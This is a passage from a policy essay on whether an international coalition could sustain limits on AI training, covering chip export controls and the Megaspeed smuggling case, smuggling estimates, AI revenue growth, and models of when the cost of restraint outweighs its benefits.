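Members of Congress worried about the Chinese military have so far been the more visible counterweight. At the December hearing, Scott described national security as a bipartisan issue (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Banks and Warren, who disagree about most things, have worked together on chip controls. Developers' lobbying may have helped them, but nothing in the public record of the 2026 bills suggests that it was decisive.

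### Would developers accept limits on themselves?

Supporting chip controls does very little harm to an American AI developer, because its competitors in China bear most of the burden. An agreement to limit training runs, however, would stop the developer from building its own next model. Anthropic's support for chip controls is therefore poor evidence that it would support such an agreement.

The developers' lobbying on state laws roughly suggests how they might divide. Munis reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois in spring 2026. OpenAI's preferred bill would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported a bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and would create a system for reporting dangerous incidents. Anthropic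 is evidently willing to accept some regulation that OpenAI would rather avoid. But publishing a safety plan is a small burden, and neither bill would limit what a company could train.

A limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose, set below the size of today's frontier training runs, would cost the developers far more. The companies could still sell their existing models, but smaller developers would gradually catch up and force down prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and investors pay partly for the better models they expect a company to build. Once outside shareholders own much of a developer, its executives would find it harder to accept a permanent limit, even if they thought it wise.

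However, a developer that fears dangerous AI, or is tired of paying for ever larger training runs, might reasonably welcome a limit that bound all its competitors, including the Chinese ones. It could save a great deal of money without falling behind its competitors. To support such a limit, the company would have to believe that governments would catch cheats, and expect to do better in a market where nobody could build a more capable model.

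Chip controls divide the industry, but a limit on training would hurt nearly all of it, so most of the industry's money would probably go toward opposing such a limit. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips, cloud companies would rent out less compute, and developers would give up their most valuable future products. By April 2026, large AI companies had already put almost $200 million into super PACs, funds that can spend without limit on elections. That is about 40 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025, though the companies disagree about regulation, so the money is not all for one cause.

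Public support would have to make up for the loss of industry allies. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, reports that roughly 80 per cent of Americans want rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slow development. Trump still signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

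## Chip controls that stay in force but are weakly enforced

A restriction can stay in force while officials put off acting against a suspected violator or leave a known loophole open. Both happened with Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed rents Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips it keeps in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. US investigators also suspect Megaspeed of sending the most advanced chips to China without a licence, which was illegal.

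### The investigation of Megaspeed

The suspicion rests partly on a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia could find. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by the research group Epoch AI in *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or may have been in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Epoch AI's own estimate allows for the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that the company's ownership is opaque and may lead back to China.

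Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illegal exports, and in November 2026 it said it took its duties under American export law "extremely seriously", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

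The US government noticed Megaspeed fairly soon. Commerce began investigating in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

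*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less orderly account of that handover from The New York Times. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official, he told them to go on handling the case by the book. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

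The two departments said their statement corrected inaccurate reporting, but it did not mention the emails or identify any errors. Moving a case to criminal prosecutors could show that the government was taking it more seriously, and isn't neglect in itself. Democrats on two House committees have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide, by 1 December, records of any contact between Nvidia and the investigators, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

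### A listing that Commerce delayed

The stronger evidence of neglect concerns the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The Associated Press called this an unusually public rebuke. It also cited a New York Times report that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China.

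Three days later President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to the Associated Press. He left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, and diplomacy was a more respectable explanation than Lutnick's reportedly close relationship with Huang. The public record does not show which mattered more. If Trump was right, fear of upsetting the trade truce delayed enforcement, even though no one has reported that China asked for the delay. In the H20 case the previous year, by contrast, officials had described an exchange for rare earths.

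A shortage of money or staff doesn't excuse the delay in listing Megaspeed, since adding a company to the Entity List takes little of either. A better defence is that prosecutors may prefer not to alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. Another is that Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. But Nvidia's "no sell" list bound only Nvidia, while an Entity List entry would have applied to every exporter, and Epoch AI notes reports that Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a server supplier.

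Bessent's complaint also needs some caution. He said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, but the administration had been licensing the H200 for China since early 2026. He was blaming a colleague during a scandal and had reason to make his own side sound tougher than it had been.

Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations involving servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips brought into the country. Its trade ministry welcomed investment in data centres but said Malaysia would not let itself be used to evade export controls. Both governments commented publicly only after the case was in the news, although Singaporean officials had joined the inspection 17 months earlier.

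### Why Chinese companies could rent the chips

Even a quick listing would have had little effect on the rental business, because American law did not treat renting out a computer as exporting it. BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion stayed in force when the chip controls began in October 2022, so a company in Beijing that could not import an H100 could still train a model on thousands of them in Malaysia.

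By 2026 exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's data centre anywhere in the world. But intermediaries based in countries such as Singapore could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy them.

Officials and lawmakers knew about this gap. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in 2025 to close it and told colleagues that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS issued guidance as late as June 2026 assuring "bona fide operators" of data centres that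 they did not have to stop using their chips, but it did not define the term.

Fatigue did not create the gap, since the 2009 opinion came 13 years before the controls. Leaving it open for so long after its effect was plain looks more like neglect. One argument for tolerating rentals but not smuggling is that rented chips stay outside China and a government can later cut off access to them.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

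On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close the gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own rules, so the wording suggests that Bessent's side had won the argument and taken over the drafting from Commerce.

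The Bureau of Industry and Security requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies significant compute to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting compute to these companies outright.

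It also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts supplying such customers later, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer will need a licence. Data centres that were already supplying them have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions".

One exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS considers these less dangerous than training advanced models. But the chips that run them can usually train a language model too, so enforcing the exception will depend on how well data centres check what their customers do.

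The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each chip shipment, while a company like Megaspeed cannot.

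The rule's threshold for "significant" compute equals about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster notes that it applies to a single data centre or to several that share work through digital links. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites would exceed it more than a hundredfold. Yet the threshold is not especially low for a treaty, because 760 H200s at peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in just over two weeks.

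### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Estimates of smuggling leave out renting because it was legal. They cover only chips physically taken into China in breach of the controls. The best recent estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all China's AI compute.

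Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same flow at both ends. To estimate how many chips left legitimate supply chains, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess was that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

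Epoch AI estimated the number of chips arriving on the Chinese black market by multiplying the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each, then adding an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000. It then averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to the first method because it rests on specific cases. The table shows the combined medians. The yearly figures do not add up exactly to the totals because the estimates are skewed towards high values.

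| Period | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents | 90% range for H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |
| Total | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.59 million |

The estimated number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in 2025, while their computing power tripled because smugglers moved to newer Blackwell chips. This does not prove that enforcement got weaker, because the H20 ban from April to July 2025 cut off a legal supply and gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers, who can charge a high mark-up. Tighter rules can therefore increase smuggling if nobody puts more effort into enforcing them.

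Two cases, Megaspeed and one involving the server maker Super Micro Computer, account for about 90% of the alleged total that Epoch AI started from. Neither has been fully tested in court. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be elsewhere in Southeast Asia, the estimate based on allegations would fall considerably.

Independent evidence points to a large trade in smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considered the data unreliable. A later analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling worth about $3 billion would explain the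 difference.

C4ADS found public records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is tiny, but the buyers evidently saw little need to hide the purchases. Trading in these chips is not a crime within China, so they had no legal reason to hide them.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is well above the 110,000 to 165,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold under its licences by late October 2026. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so weak enforcement has probably given China more computing power so far than the H200 decision.

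### Prosecutions that came late

The US government is still enforcing its chip controls. The Department of Justice says prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. It also says that the Commerce Department's financial penalties across all export controls have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

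The largest case concerns Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan general manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that the men sent servers worth about $2.5 billion to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, which had them forwarded to Chinese buyers. They also say that the company did not have room to store or use that many servers, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips.

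Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when the charges became public. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself of wrongdoing.

Prosecutions for illegal chip exports tend to come long after the chips have gone. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on preventing chip trafficking, describes a case in which prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022, the month the controls started. The paper notes that the controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up, so investigators have to reconstruct each route from shipping and payment records. This reflects the design of the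 controls more than a loss of will to enforce them, but it makes neglect easier because officials who prefer not to look will seldom see proof of violations.

### How exposure produced a tighter rule

The Times published its report on the Megaspeed investigation on 9 November 2026. Huang resigned three days later, and the same day a group of senators wrote to Commerce asking it to deal with remote access and smuggling. The new rule appeared on 16 November.

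It runs to 132 pages, and Wiley calls it "long-awaited", so officials presumably did much of the work before the scandal broke. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the government used a procedure that let it skip the usual advance notice and public comment. The scandal made further delay embarrassing, which strengthened departments that already favoured stricter enforcement, but it probably did not change what most of the government wanted.

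Weak enforcement is easier to reverse than a repeal. The controls were still law, investigators already had a case, and Congress had bills ready. By contrast, Paul Volcker's inquiry exposed the abuses of the Oil-for-Food Programme only after the embargo on Iraq had ended, when it was too late to tighten enforcement.

But exposure does not always work this quickly. Journalists published allegations against Megaspeed in 2025, but the government left the company off the Entity List for months. The difference in November 2026 was that the story involved suspected espionage and the head of one of America's most important companies. A coalition cannot count on a similar scandal each time its members lose interest.

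The reversal also can't recover the chips that smugglers have already taken to China, or the models that Chinese companies trained on rented ones.

It is too early to tell how long the stricter approach will last. On 20 November Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries where China might take them over, but he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. Officials will have wide discretion in applying the rule, and the Commerce Department, which had delayed the listing of Megaspeed, will receive applications for the new licences.

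## How the cost of restraint changes as AI becomes more valuable

States that keep a fixed limit on AI give up more each year. Suppose a group of states bans training runs above a certain size. At first, each member gives up only the models its companies would have built in the next few months. After three years, it has given up everything that three years of larger runs would have produced. If frontier training compute had kept doubling every six months, as Ansari estimates, the largest runs would by then have been 64 times as large as when the ban began.

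An agreement would slow this growth, since companies would buy fewer chips for training and investors would stop funding models that nobody could legally build. But chips would keep improving for other uses. A member thinking of leaving would compare what its companies could build under the limit with what they could build without it, and leaving would look more attractive over time.

### Revenue, investment and use

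The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a good guide to how fast AI's commercial value is growing, because both companies mainly sell access to AI models. They usually report it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which is also the source for the first two rows of the table. Anthropic's latest figure comes from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), and OpenAI's comes from *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

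| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| October (Anthropic) and November (OpenAI) 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

Most forecasters expected AI revenue to grow more slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd's own forecast for frontier AI revenue was $225 billion, which he admits may prove too high. The two companies would have to grow by about 70 per cent in a month to reach that figure by themselves.

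Growth has recently been less even. OpenAI's run rate did not change between the end of September and the end of November, when it was about 20 per cent below what the company had expected, partly because its GPT-6.2 model disappointed customers. Run rates are also informal, and companies calculate them in different ways. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier figures for the company. Anthropic's accounts are firmer evidence. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026), although Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). The combined run rate has risen by about a quarter since August, which would roughly double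 it in a year if the pace continued.

Investment is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta on data centres, equipment and other capital projects at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of its total. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left over after such spending, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion.

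Anthropic has also promised to spend more than it earns. It has signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of the cost to come by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its run rate in October. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) put the amount due in the next 12 months at $70 billion. If a government stopped Anthropic from growing, the company might be unable to pay, and its suppliers and lenders would share the losses. Each such contract adds to the number of firms that a limit would hurt.

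The rest of the economy depends on AI much less. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. So most of the measurable cost of a limit would at first fall on AI companies, their suppliers and their investors.

Revenue is only a rough guide to G, the cost of restraint. AI's growth has raised the cost of today's chip controls much less than these figures might suggest, because Nvidia can sell most of its chips elsewhere. An agreement to limit training would cost more, but companies could still sell the models they already had. They would lose the extra income from better models but save the high cost of developing them. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*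 (Landymore, 2026). Governments would have to guess how much extra income companies were giving up, because the better models would not exist.

### When the cost would overtake the benefit

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the growth rates. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured B, the harm that a member's own enforcement prevents, in the same unit as G. With policing costs set to zero, a member enforces as long as B is at least as large as G.

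Suppose that B starts at eight times G, that G doubles every year and that B grows by 50 per cent a year. After t years, B is 8 × 1.5ᵗ and G is 2ᵗ. They are equal when (2/1.5)ᵗ = 8, which gives

t = ln 8 / ln(2/1.5) ≈ 7.2 years.

B is still slightly larger than G in year seven, at 137 to 128, but by year eight G is larger, at 256 to 205. G would equal B after about 4.1 years if B grew by only 20 per cent a year, and would never equal it if B also doubled every year.

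| Yearly growth in B | G doubles each year | G triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 20 per cent | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 50 per cent | 7.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 per cent | Never | 5.1 years |

If B started at 16 times G instead of eight, the two lines would cross after 9.6 years instead of 7.2. Doubling the initial margin, or halving G once, therefore delays the crossing by only 2.4 years, while a lasting change in either growth rate can determine whether they cross at all.

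The cost of an oil embargo has no such upward trend. With the same margin and a constant B, G would have to jump eightfold to break the embargo, and enforcement could resume when prices fell. The 2026 price shock led the United States to loosen sanctions even though fuel prices rose by far less than that, which suggests that its margin was already small. An AI agreement could lose even a wide margin without any shock.

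But AI's growth may slow. You and Bye describe a scenario in which frontier AI matures as other technologies have, with revenue growth falling from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 per cent and then to between 20 and 30 per cent. Suppose G follows that path, growing for one year at each of the faster rates and by 25 per cent a year after that. If B grows by 50 per cent a year, it never falls below three times G. If B grows by 20 per cent a year, G catches up after about 13.5 years instead of 4.1. An agreement that survived the first few years of rapid growth might then last a long time.

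You and Bye do not claim to know whether growth will slow in this way. Revenue surged after ChatGPT appeared and again when coding agents improved in late 2025, and a further advance could start another surge. They point out that tripling every year would bring frontier AI to the size of today's world economy in about six years, but they do not consider this a reasonable forecast.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

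Restraint may also become harder to carry out over time. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide they want to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his plan for restraint on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

His argument starts from the point that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while running the finished model takes only a few. Anyone can also copy it, since the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. A developer that trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or help to build one that could, would have no known way to prove to other states that it had deleted every copy. Governments therefore have to control training, which is much easier to find.

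Several trends make training harder to control. Chips are spreading to more owners and countries. Researchers are learning to train one model across many small sites. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Meanwhile, people and armies come to rely on AI, and companies make investments that pay off only if progress continues.

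Nobody knows how far these trends can go before restraint becomes impossible, so Barnett advises governments to prepare now. He recommends that they track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips do, follow the capabilities of new models and begin talks with rivals. He considers these steps fairly cheap and does not ask governments to halt development today.

Barnett gives strong evidence that better algorithms are reducing the compute needed to train a given model, but weak evidence of how fast. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year at peak speed. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train now and that requirement fell threefold a year, it would be low enough in just under five years for those 16 chips to train the model in a year. If it fell sixtyfold a year, it would reach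 that level in about 15 months. Restrictions on research might slow the decline, but Barnett acknowledges that states would find them hard to verify and that AI systems able to do research themselves would make the restrictions far less effective.

This trend also affects the other terms in the inequality. Policing costs rise as inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and the crossing times above don't include that increase. If evasion becomes easy, each member's own enforcement also averts less harm, so B falls.

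The spread of chips is easier to document. Smugglers have probably taken far more advanced chips into China than a training run at the draft's limit would need. But Chinese officials may know which data centres hold the chips that American officials have lost track of. If China joined an agreement, it could declare these chips, though other members would have to trust that it had declared them all.

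Barnett's point about dependence is weaker, at least for now. His plan would let people keep using existing models, so a hospital or a bank that relied on one would not lose it. Reliance on today's AI makes a limit more burdensome mainly if users expect to need better models, or if governments cannot separate training from ordinary use. Barnett writes that, in the worst case, states that did not trust their monitoring might have to switch off their chips altogether. People would then lose the existing uses too.

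He also expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI will be worried enough to punish violators. The American grain embargo gives reason to doubt this, since governments that had pledged not to exploit it soon did.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose control of AI development and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, and all five concern better training methods or the existence of dangerous models. He puts none of the five political ones in that group, and thinks governments could reverse three of them. If he is right, the loss of political will is among the easier problems to repair, but even a short lapse in enforcement could do permanent damage if someone trained a dangerous model during it, because the model would still exist after enforcement resumed.

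The paper does not resolve one drawback of early action. A government that acts soon gives up little, but it may also see little danger, because the most dangerous systems do not exist yet. B and G are both small at the start, and the margin between them could be thin. This is less of a problem for Barnett's preparations than for a ban, since tracking chips gives up very little.

### Does the danger grow as fast as the gains?

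The improvements that make a model more valuable often make it more dangerous. A model that is better at finding software flaws is worth more both to a company that wants to fix them and to a criminal who wants to exploit them. If capability drives both B and G, they may grow at similar rates, in which case they would cross very late or never. This is the most important reply to the claim that AI's value must wear a coalition down, because it concerns a growth rate.

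But governments act on the danger they perceive, which may lag behind the actual danger. Companies report their gains every quarter, while evidence of the danger comes from occasional incidents, experts' forecasts and evaluations, which test whether models can do harmful things. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes evaluations as an immature science. A small change in how testers word a question can alter a result a great deal, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

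Better tests could therefore help to keep a coalition together. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's proposal to identify the evidence that would convince policymakers and the public, and then design tests to produce it. One possibility is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A clear positive result would raise every member's estimate of B at once, while a clear negative result might reasonably lead them to relax the limit.

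A successful limit on training dangerous models also removes some of the evidence for keeping it, because nobody sees what those models would have done. After five years without a disaster, a company's lobbyists could argue that this proves the danger was exaggerated, and officials would find it hard to show that the limit had prevented one.

### Keeping existing uses legal

An agreement costs its members less if it stops only new frontier training. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many people and firms have yet to adopt existing ones. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if progress stopped in August 2027 and combined revenue had passed $300 billion a year. Companies could also use data centres built for training for other work. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*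 (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

How much this helps over time depends on how much of the growth in AI's value comes from existing models rather than new ones. Suppose AI is worth 100 when the limit begins. Its value would double each year without the limit, but grows by 50 per cent a year with existing models only. The cost of restraint is the difference between those two values.

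| Years after the limit | Value with no limit | Value of existing models | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 225 | 175 |
| 3 | 800 | 338 | 462 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 506 | 1,094 |

In the first year, members give up only a quarter of what AI would have been worth, which should make the agreement much easier to sign. By the fourth year, they give up more than two-thirds. If B starts at 800 and grows by 50 per cent a year, the value they give up overtakes B after 7.6 years, only five months later than if they had given up all of AI's value from the start.

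If most of the growth instead came from new customers and new uses for existing models, and the value of those models grew by 90 per cent a year, the crossing would come after about 10.3 years. Better models and wider adoption have both mattered, according to You and Bye, and the surges that followed ChatGPT and the better coding agents suggest that better models matter a lot. OpenAI's flat autumn seems to support this too, but it is weak evidence because customers who disliked GPT-6.2 could switch to a competitor's newer model. Under a limit that bound every developer, they would have no better model to switch to.

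All this assumes that inspectors can tell ordinary use from forbidden training, which is still hard to do.

### Sharing the benefits

Members could also lower G by sharing what frontier AI produces. Several proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would let a joint international laboratory train models larger than any company or country would be allowed to train alone. Tolga Bilge's proposal would reserve training runs above 10²³ operations for the laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵, including the laboratory's. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal would reserve runs above 10²⁴ for the laboratory.

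A member would gain less by leaving the agreement if leaving ended its access to the laboratory's models. If it could earn 10 a year by training its own models and receives 6 a year from the laboratory's, losing access reduces what it gains by leaving to 4 a year. If B grows by 50 per cent a year and G, the gain from leaving, doubles each year, that 60 per cent cut delays the point at which G overtakes B by about 3.2 years.

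The delay lasts only if the shared benefits grow as fast as what the member could earn alone. If the shared benefits stayed at 6 while the value of the member's own models doubled to 20, leaving would be worth 14 within a year. The laboratory would therefore have to keep producing more capable models, which may be what the agreement is meant to prevent. Sharing is better suited to an agreement that puts frontier development under joint control than to one that stops it.

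Sharing also does least for the most important members. A small country with no AI industry might receive far more from a joint laboratory than it could build itself. The United States, whose companies lead the field, might receive less than it gave up. A payment to the US government also wouldn't make up for the losses of the firms that lobby it. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and part of that price was for models it had yet to build. Compensating such firms would be very expensive, and the cost would rise with each year an agreement was delayed.

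### Raising the limit to keep members on board

The remaining way to hold down the cost of restraint is to move the limit. Published proposals start with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and most accept that members would have to revise the figure regularly. Miotti and Wasil suggest a meeting at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think a review might be necessary every couple of months.

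These reviews are meant to lower the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year. The table takes a limit of 10²⁴ operations and assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the bottom of Barnett's range. The last column shows how much compute the original algorithms would have needed to match the largest run permitted after four years.

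| What members do each year | Limit after four years | Equivalent with the original algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the limit by two-thirds | 1.2 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Leave it alone | 10²⁴ | 81 times as much |
| Double it | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,296 times as much |

Commercial pressure favors raising the limit, which gives companies new models to sell, gives investors a reason to stay and makes leaving the agreement less attractive. If members raised it fourfold a year, as fast as frontier training compute has been growing, the largest permitted training run would stay the same fraction of the largest possible one. The cost of restraint would then grow much more slowly, but the limit would no longer keep any level of capability permanently out of reach. A limit that stayed at one-hundredth of the frontier, for example, would delay each size of training run by about 3.3 years.

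Whether that is acceptable depends on the aim. A coalition against a rival wants to stay ahead, so it can accept improvements in the rival's technology as long as its own improves at least as fast. An agreement that includes the rival is meant to keep everyone away from models that could do catastrophic harm, and those models would be just as dangerous if they arrived three years later. The delay helps only if researchers use it to learn how to make such models safe. One proposal, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would prohibit the riskiest models until adequate safeguards exist.

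Regular reviews also give companies repeated chances to lobby, and their effect depends heavily on what happens when members cannot agree. If the limit stays where it is unless members vote to lower it, a few reluctant governments can weaken the agreement by doing nothing. If the limit falls automatically unless they vote to stop it, a government that has tired of the agreement has to say so openly. Automatic cuts are harder to neglect, but they also make members give up more every year without being asked, and some might prefer to leave.

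## Fear of a rival's AI as a reason to keep enforcing

Coalition members may tolerate growing losses from restraint if greater fear of the target also raises B, the harm they think their own enforcement averts. The American political scientist Stephen Walt developed the best-known theory of how fear holds states together.

### What balance-of-threat theory predicts

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt argued that states ally against the state they find most threatening, which he called balancing. Earlier theorists thought that states ally against the most powerful one. Walt found that bandwagoning, or siding with the threatening state, was much rarer than balancing.

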